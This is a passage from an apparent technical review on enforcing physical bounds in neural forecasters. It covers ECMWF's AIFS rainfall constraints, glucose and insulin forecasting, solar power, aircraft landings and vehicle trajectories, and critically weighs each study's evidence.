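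Other research is consistent with this account but does not settle it. Sha and colleagues (2025) reduced drizzle in FuXi's forecasts by making the model conserve mass and energy, but their method also corrected negative rainfall values. The AIFS experiment suggests that this correction may have caused some of the reduction.

Moldovan and colleagues also discuss the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Missed rain would then produce a weak gradient. They expect the network to separate dry and wet weather in much the same way, but they haven't tested this. A raw output of −5 mm would become a forecast of −0.05 mm, so ECMWF would have to clip the results again.

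### Would a threshold have worked as well?

The second reviewer accepted that the ReLU reduces drizzle but doubted that the model had to be trained with it. ECMWF could have taken the old model's forecasts and set any rainfall below 0.1 mm per day to zero. The reviewer also noticed that the improvement in rainfall stayed about the same from the first day of the forecast to the last, as one would expect from a correction applied afterwards.

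In *Response to Reviewers*, Moldovan and colleagues reply that if an unbounded network gives dry weather and drizzle the same small positive values, no threshold applied afterwards can separate them, so removing false drizzle would remove real drizzle too. They say the improvement is steady because rainfall doesn't feed into the next step, so the bound makes the same correction at every step.

The reply is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the reviewer's alternative, because a threshold would also make the same correction at every step. Moldovan and colleagues could have tested this without retraining by applying several thresholds to the unbounded network's forecasts, but they didn't report such a test. Their evidence shows that bounding during training is better than clipping at zero, but not that it's better than a well-chosen threshold.

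The same reviewer suggested correcting convective rain afterwards by lowering it to the total wherever it is higher, which would guarantee the rule just as well. Moldovan and colleagues answer that a network trained with the fraction has to learn how rain divides into its convective and large-scale parts, while a later correction only hides the inconsistency. They again rely on argument and report no accuracy comparison for convective rain.

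Moldovan and colleagues had better evidence on blurring. The reviewer suspected that the new version scored well because its forecasts were smoother, which tends to lower the squared error. They added an analysis of pressure patterns, which showed about as much fine detail in the new version's forecasts as in those of AIFS 0.2.1. The networks with and without the rainfall bound also had the same loss and training schedule, so these factors can't explain the difference between the two networks.

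The reviewer warned that cutting off negative values can raise the mean, as it did in the clipped normal distribution above, and asked for a comparison with satellite measurements. Moldovan and colleagues replied that the unbounded network already predicts too much light rain and that the bound removes this bias. They declined to make the comparison, so their results don't show how the bound affects average rainfall in each region.

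### The rain fault in version 1.0

AIFS Single 1.0.0, which became operational on 25 February 2025, introduced the bounds, but they didn't prevent a new rainfall fault. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the model forecast rain day after day at certain grid points under high pressure and cloudless skies. One point was in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

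ECMWF staff called the fault "Rain Pox", after the spots it made on the map. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, traces it to soil moisture, which version 1.0.0 had added as an input and output. The training loss gave soil moisture too much weight, and the network learned a false link from wet soil to rain. In reality, the main effect is that rain wets the soil. The fault appeared when an update to the IFS changed the soil moisture from which AIFS starts its forecasts. On 14 May, ECMWF made an emergency repair to the soil moisture in the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). The repair probably concerned the same change, though the notice doesn't mention AIFS.

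ECMWF reduced the weight of soil moisture in the loss by a factor of 100 and retrained the network, and the spots disappeared. This change is the main difference between versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0. The version history in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS* lists no changes to the architecture and describes the two versions as equivalent in skill. It dates the release of 1.1.0 to 27 August 2025, as do Moldovan and colleagues, but an ECMWF notice to users (2025) gives 31 July. The abstract of the 2026 paper mistakenly gives version 1.0.0's February date for version 1.1.0.

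The false rain satisfied every bound. Its values were positive, and a bound on convective rain does not correct an error in the total. The main evaluation could not have revealed the fault either, because it used forecasts from 2023, before the soil moisture changed.

### Inconsistencies that remain

ECMWF also lists cases of rain without cloud. AIFS bounds rain and cloud separately, and no rule connects them. A hard rule against rain without cloud would sometimes exclude correct forecasts, because rainfall is a six-hour total while cloud cover describes a single moment. A shower can pass and leave a clear sky before the six hours are over.

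The list includes small amounts of rain, below about 0.1 mm in six hours, that AIFS repeatedly predicts over the Sahara and other dry regions. It also includes AIFS predicting completely clear and completely overcast skies too rarely, although clipping to 0–1 allows both. Predicting the average outcome still minimises the expected squared error, and that average is 50% cloud if the sky is equally likely to be clear or overcast.

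In tests from February 2025, convective rain made up 47% of global rainfall in AIFS Single and 56% in the IFS, although the two models' total rainfall was similar. Both shares satisfy the rule, and ECMWF notes that it is hard to verify which is right.

### Version 2 and the ensemble

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded AIFS Single and AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble of possible forecasts, to version 2. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS Single keeps its core architecture and that AIFS ENS now uses the same bounds as AIFS Single. Every ensemble member therefore has non-negative rain and no more convective rain than total rain.

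ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes tiny, apparently unphysical amounts of rain in dry regions in the first version of the ensemble. That version was trained on a form of the CRPS, the score for probability forecasts described above, so squared error isn't the only cause of drizzle. The simpler part of the explanation applies to both kinds of training, because an unbounded network has to output exactly zero to predict no rain. Clare and colleagues say that the bounds reduce the false rain in the ensemble, but version 2 also has a new loss and new connections in the network, and they report no separate test of the bounds.

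ECMWF had to release version 2 together with Cycle 50r1, a major update of the IFS, because AIFS starts from IFS data. When ECMWF started the old AIFS from the new data, errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Training on five months of trial data from the new cycle removed most of the added error. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found temperature errors in parts of the Arctic 30% higher than those of version 1.1 started from the old data. They also report that AIFS Single now produces less blurred forecasts, though its average scores are slightly worse.

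The update also changed the definition of convective rain. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the IFS now passes part of the rain and snow formed in convection, ordinarily 40%, to the part of the model that handles large-scale rain. Convective rain still can't exceed total rain under the new definition. But a network that learned the convective fraction from older data would now tend to predict too much convective rain, even though all its forecasts would satisfy this constraint.

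## Tests in medicine, solar power, aviation and road traffic

ECMWF measured the effect of its rainfall bound by retraining the network without it. Studies in other fields where a bad forecast can hurt people are smaller, and several include no such comparison.

### Insulin doses checked by a forecast

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much insulin can push it dangerously low. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, present TSODE, a controller that forecasts the effect of each dose before giving it.

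Every three minutes, a learned policy proposes a dose of up to 3 units, favouring doses that worked well before at similar glucose levels and trends. A forecaster then predicts the next 30 minutes of glucose, assuming that dose. The forecaster is a neural differential equation. One network condenses the last 30 minutes of readings into a list of numbers z, and another predicts how fast z changes:

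dz/dt = f(z)

A numerical routine computes how z changes over time, and a final step converts z into a predicted glucose level and a variance at each moment.

A filter then applies two tests to the forecast. W is the average predicted glucose, with the near future weighted most heavily, and it must be at least L. S is the average rate of change, and it must be at least −γ, so that glucose doesn't fall too fast. Both must hold with high probability:

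P(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α

The filter allows for uncertainty by using conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from the forecaster's past errors. Suppose the actual average was no more than 20 mg/dL below the forecast in 95% of past cases. A forecast average of 85 then counts as 65, which fails if L is 70. When a dose fails, the filter searches for the largest passing dose below it, and gives no insulin if it finds none.

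The forecast has no lower limit, so it can predict a fall in glucose to 50. The limit on low glucose applies to the dose instead.

When glucose is high and rising, the controller skips the forecast check and applies only fixed limits, such as a cap on the insulin still active in the body and another cap late at night. This exception makes some sense because an overly strict filter could withhold insulin when the patient needs it. But this is also when a controller tends to give large doses in quick succession, and their combined effect can arrive well after the 30 minutes the forecast covers.

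Liu and colleagues tested TSODE only in the UVA/Padova simulator, a standard computer model of people with type 1 diabetes. The table gives averages for six virtual adults over 14 days.

| Controller | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| TSODE | 83.75% | 8.83% |
| Conventional feedback control | 77.58% | 21.76% |
| Predictive control with the same kind of learned policy | 75.89% | 23.10% |
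| Fixed mealtime rule | 15.04% | 0% |

The abstract's figure of 87.9% in range is the average for the three adults whose results appear individually. TSODE's patients still spent about two hours a day below 70. Liu and colleagues didn't test TSODE without its filter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the other controllers comes from the filter.

### Forecasts that fall when insulin rises

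A dose filter is only useful if its forecaster has learned that insulin lowers glucose. If the forecaster predicts the opposite, a larger dose looks safer and the filter lets it through. Namazi and Shakeri found this kind of error in several glucose forecasters. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) describe a likely cause in *PMB-NN*. Automated pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is already rising, so extra insulin often comes before higher glucose in the records.

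The remedy is a rule on the slope of the forecast. If y is the predicted glucose, u the insulin dose and d the carbohydrate eaten, the rule is

∂y/∂u ≤ 0 and ∂y/∂d ≥ 0

This limits how the forecast responds to its inputs and leaves its value free, so a forecast of 50 mg/dL remains possible. An output layer that corrects one prediction at a time can't enforce it, but the structure of the network can. In a very simple design, the forecast is

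y = p − s·u

where the network computes p and s from everything except the dose, and a softplus keeps s positive. The slope is then −s for every input. With p = 180 and s = 20, a dose of 2 units gives 140 and a dose of 3 gives 120.

Monotonic networks also allow curved responses. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes*, Calzavara (2023) set out to build one whose forecasts fall with insulin and rise with carbohydrate. *Enhancing the Physiological Plausibility of GAN-Generated Blood Glucose in Type 1 Diabetes* (Pellizzari, Prendin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to a network that generates artificial glucose data. The network's responses became more plausible, and the distribution of its glucose values did not differ significantly from that of the original data. The slope matters at least as much in a simulator as in a forecaster, because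 people use simulators to try out doses. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) also builds physiological constraints into networks that simulate individual patients.

The clearest measurements of a hard slope rule come from a different kind of model. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, use a Gaussian process, whose forecast is a straight-line function of the inputs plus a weighted sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example. The bumps can push the forecast up as the dose rises, but only so steeply. Their slope never exceeds

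B = ‖α‖ · √N · σ² / (|l| · √e)

where N is the number of examples, α the list of their weights, σ² the height of a bump and l its width in the direction of the dose. (Here e is the constant 2.718.) Training requires the straight-line part to fall by more than B per unit of insulin, so the total always falls. Cai and colleagues call this condition equivalent to the slope rule, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. It can reject models that obey the rule.

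The forecasts were tested on hospital records from 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. With the rule, nearly 100% of forecasts responded in the right direction, compared with 67.8% for type 1 and 59.4% for type 2 without it. Accuracy also improved. For type 2, the rule reduced the average error from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL after meals and from 30.1 to 28.4 mg/dL overnight, although the overnight confidence intervals overlapped. The model started with only two days of data per patient, and a correct rule helps most when data are that limited.

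Cai and colleagues don't explain why the figure is "nearly" 100%, but the rule covers only a single step, while the forecasts are rollouts. An early fall in predicted glucose feeds into later steps, and nothing fixes the direction of that indirect effect.

Hospital records can't show whether the recommended doses would have been safe, because they contain only the glucose that followed the doses doctors gave. Cai and colleagues could therefore check only how closely the recommendations matched the doctors' doses. For type 1 diabetes, 65.1% of the recommended mealtime doses were within 20% of the doctors'. They also tried the method on ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, where the median time in range was 90.1%, compared with 85.9% for the standard formula patients use to calculate mealtime doses. The median time below 70 mg/dL was zero for both. Although the meals differed from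 those in the TSODE study and the formula had each virtual patient's exact settings, the formula's result suggests that the methods TSODE was compared with were weak.

### A soft slope rule

Zhang and colleagues tried a penalty instead. They trained a network alongside a simple equation for glucose G:

dG/dt = −k·(G − G₀) − S·I + K·C

I is the insulin still active in the body, and C is the carbohydrate not yet absorbed. Without either, glucose returns to G₀ at a rate set by k. Training adjusts all four constants for each patient but keeps S and K from going below zero, so in the equation insulin never raises glucose and carbohydrate never lowers it.

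The loss is the network's squared error plus the squared difference between its forecast and the equation's. Because the two terms have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the network's forecast is halfway between the measured value and the equation's forecast. If the measured glucose was 200 and the equation predicted 180, a forecast of 190 minimizes the loss. After training, the network runs without the equation, so nothing guarantees its slope.

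Twenty-five people with automated pumps each recorded six to eight weeks of data. To test the slope, Zhang and colleagues took moments when glucose was at least 180, added 2 units of insulin to the input, and checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. The errors in the table are for the recordings that included background insulin.

| Model | Right direction | Error at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Error at 120 minutes (mg/dL) |
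|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with the equation | 85% | 16.24 | 30.20 |
| Same network without the equation | 71% | 16.23 | 30.46 |
| Transformer | 41% | 16.03 | 30.12 |
| GRU | 11% | 15.81 | 30.32 |
| LSTM | 1% | 17.52 | 31.18 |
| Equation alone | 100% | 18.89 | 33.53 |

The GRU, a recurrent network, had the lowest average error at 30 minutes, so anyone choosing a forecaster by that measure would have picked it. But its predictions almost always moved in the wrong direction in response to insulin.

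The penalty barely changed accuracy in these recordings, but in recordings without background insulin it lowered the 30-minute error from 16.65 to 15.38. The 85% overstates how well the method works, because an unchanged forecast counts as correct and the 2 extra units lowered the typical one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. When Zhang and colleagues raised the input for active insulin instead of adding a new dose, only 57% of forecasts responded correctly. The I·S term in the equation has the right sign, but the network has evidently learned it only in part, so a dose filter could not safely rely on its forecasts.

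### Solar power: a sigmoid or a clip

Grid operators use solar forecasts to plan how much other generation they will need. Solar panels can't produce less than zero power, and their installed capacity is a reasonable ceiling on hourly output. In *MATNet*, Tortora, Conte and colleagues (2026) build both limits into a network that forecasts the next 24 hours. Its last layer is a sigmoid, and multiplying the sigmoid's output by the capacity gives the predicted power.

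In a year of test data from 26 rooftops around Newcastle, Australia, MATNet's typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.45% of capacity, compared with 12.62% for the best earlier method. The sigmoid kept every forecast within the limits, but Tortora and colleagues didn't train a version without it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Most of the improvement comes from weather data that the earlier methods lacked. Without weather for the day ahead, MATNet's error was 10.24%. Archived forecasts weren't available, so Tortora and colleagues used the weather that occurred, with 5% noise added, which made the weather inputs unrealistically good.

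A sigmoid never returns exactly zero, which makes it an odd choice for predicting solar power at night. At a raw output of −5, the network would predict that a 100-kilowatt installation generates 0.67 kilowatts at midnight. Predicting a fraction of capacity lets the limits carry over to other sites. Tortora and colleagues ran the trained network on five installations on other continents, four of them in a different type of climate, with capacities from 6.3 to 6,600 kilowatts. The limits held at all five, while the error ranged from 6.7% to 17.7% of capacity.

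Rahmath, Alameen and Abdellatif (2026), in *Climate-aware hybrid Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for interpretable solar radiation forecasting*, forecast the sunlight reaching the ground one hour ahead in five Saudi cities, using NASA's POWER database. One network handles steady skies and another handles the rest, and a final step clips negative forecasts to zero. For the upper limit, they describe predicting a fraction of the sunlight expected under a clear sky, then multiplying that fraction by the clear-sky value. This keeps forecasts on a sensible scale but doesn't cap them, because a predicted fraction of 1.3 still gives a forecast 30% above the clear-sky value.

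Rahmath and colleagues counted a forecast as impossible if it was negative or more than 1.2 times the clear-sky value. (Clouds can briefly raise sunlight above the clear-sky level.) The combined model had no violations, compared with 0.08% for the ordinary network alone and 2.34% for the steady-sky network alone. Nearly all of those violations were at the upper limit, where clipping at zero has no effect. The combined model's lowest forecasts in the five cities were between 0.8 and 2.1 watts per square metre, whereas a clipped forecast would be exactly zero, so the clip may never have changed a forecast.

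The combined model's typical error was 3.7 watts per square metre, compared with about 11 for the ordinary network, but the two models differ in much more than the clip. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The errors listed for three kinds of sky in the city of Abha imply an overall error of 6.7, but the reported overall error is 4.9.

Neither solar study isolates the effect of its bounds, so ECMWF's rainfall experiment is still better evidence on whether bounding predictions during training works better than clipping them at zero afterwards.

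A third solar test used a rule that operators impose. When an inverter's electronics overheat, the plant reduces the inverter's power to protect it. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, added this rule to the training of a network that predicts an inverter's output at a plant in Arizona. The typical error around midday fell by about a third. The inputs already included a flag for overheating, but the ordinary network had not learned how overheating affects output. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the new forecasts still broke the rule.

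### Aircraft landings

The same study includes a test on 7,542 landings on one runway at Atlanta's airport in January 2019. The network takes 35 seconds of an approach as input and predicts the aircraft's latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and course over the last 15 seconds before touchdown.

The network has a distribution over its weights, like those of Yang and colleagues. They put their rules into the prior, while Huang and colleagues add them to the training objective, which becomes

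usual loss − λ · E[f(x, y)]

The score f is zero when a forecast obeys a rule and negative when it doesn't, and E averages over draws of the weights. The scheme works with any rule that someone can score. For the landings, altitude had to be lower than it was three time steps earlier, all five variables had to stay within set ranges, and altitude and speed at touchdown had to fall within narrower ranges.

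Huang and colleagues deliberately made these constraints soft because, they point out, real landings occasionally break them. For example, a pilot who abandons a landing climbs, and a hard rule that altitude must fall would make that climb impossible to forecast. They also suggest comparing the forecast of a normal landing with the actual flight and warning the control tower when the two diverge. A forecast that always looks like a normal landing is useful for that purpose, as long as nobody treats it as a prediction of what could go wrong.

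All variables in the table are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the squared errors are in ten-thousandths.

| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude violations | 675 | 454 |
| Squared error, all variables, 15 seconds | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Squared error, all variables, last point | 3.17 | 2.49 |
| Squared error, altitude, last point | 5.19 | 2.66 |
| Spread of altitude forecasts, last point | 0.0118 | 0.0042 |

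The rules removed about a third of the altitude violations. They helped most at touchdown, where the altitude rule is tightest, and made predictions of latitude and course very slightly worse.

The rules narrowed the spread much more than they reduced the error, although Huang and colleagues present the narrower spread as a benefit. Taking square roots gives a typical altitude error at the last point of 0.023 without the rules and 0.016 with them. That error was about twice the spread without the rules and almost four times the spread with them. The spread reflects only uncertainty about the weights, so it needn't match the whole error, but a controller who read it as a margin of error would be misled more with the rules than without them.

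Huang and colleagues also describe a version of the method they call hard, which adjusts a multiplier for each rule during training. They tested it on an invented curve that had to rise and stay between a floor and a ceiling. Its predictions broke no rule at any of 200 test points, and its squared error was 0.005, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary network. But this version applies the rules only during training, so it doesn't guarantee that predictions for other inputs will follow them. Huang and colleagues didn't use it on the landings.

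### Drivable paths for other vehicles

A forecast of a nearby car's path can be accurate and still describe a motion that no car could make. Suppose a car drives straight ahead and a network predicts its position every 0.1 seconds, with sideways errors that alternate between 5 cm left and 5 cm right. Each position is very accurate, but driving through all of them would take a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

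Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, combine the network with a model of how vehicles move. The network predicts controls instead of positions. For each time step h it gives an acceleration a and a steering angle δ, and a range formula keeps both within limits. The motion model then calculates the path. In a simple version, with speed v, heading θ and a distance ℓ between the axles, each step is

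v ← v + h·a

θ ← θ + h·v·tan(δ)/ℓ

x ← x + h·v·cos(θ)

y ← y + h·v·sin(θ)

The turning radius here is ℓ/tan(δ), so a limit on curvature, which is nonlinear in the positions, becomes a simple range for the steering angle δ. With axles ℓ = 2.7 m apart and a maximum steering angle of 35°, no predicted path can have a turning radius below 3.9 m. DiffSlack, which predicts positions, needs an iterative correction to restore the curvature and spacing of its paths, though it also has to avoid obstacles.

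A fixed steering limit allows turns that are too sharp at high speed. At 10 m/s, a turn with a radius of 3.9 m would require a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s². If the tyres can provide at most 8 m/s², then tan(δ) can be at most 8ℓ/v², so δ can be at most about 12° at 10 m/s. The limit changes with the speed at every step, and the same range formula can enforce it.

Cui and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best existing methods on real driving data, and that the motion model can be added to any learned predictor. These bounds exclude only what a vehicle can't do, so the forecast can still include a driver running a stop sign. In its car-following test, ConstraintNet also bounded acceleration, but the network was choosing the car's own actions.

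The guarantee depends on how accurate the motion model is. The equations above assume that the wheels roll without sliding, so a car always moves in the direction its wheels point. A network with this layer therefore can't predict a skid, which is when the driver behind most needs a correct forecast. The layer also requires the other car's initial heading. If the sensors measure it with an error of 5°, a path that continues straight is 2.6 m off after 30 m, even though every part of it is drivable.

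### Real data and simulations

Many of the earlier tests used simulated data, including those on ConstraintNet's car, the power grids, the river flows and most of DiffSlack's paths. The table shows what kind of data the main tests in this section used.

| Data | Study | Enforcement | Error without and with the rule | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Cai and colleagues | Slope limit in training | 41.3 and 34.2 mg/dL | Almost none |
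| Pump and sensor records | Zhang and colleagues | Penalty | 16.23 and 16.24 mg/dL | 15% after an added dose |
| Rooftop output, near-perfect weather inputs | Tortora and colleagues | Sigmoid | Not compared | None possible |
| NASA sunlight data | Rahmath and colleagues | Scaling, then clipping | Not compared separately | None found |
| Recorded landings | Huang and colleagues | Penalty | 3.03 and 2.85 ten-thousandths | 454 of 675 |
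| Recorded driving | Cui and colleagues | Motion model | Better than earlier methods | None within the model |
| Simulated patients | Liu and colleagues | Filter on the dose | Not compared | Glucose below 70 for 8.83% of the time |
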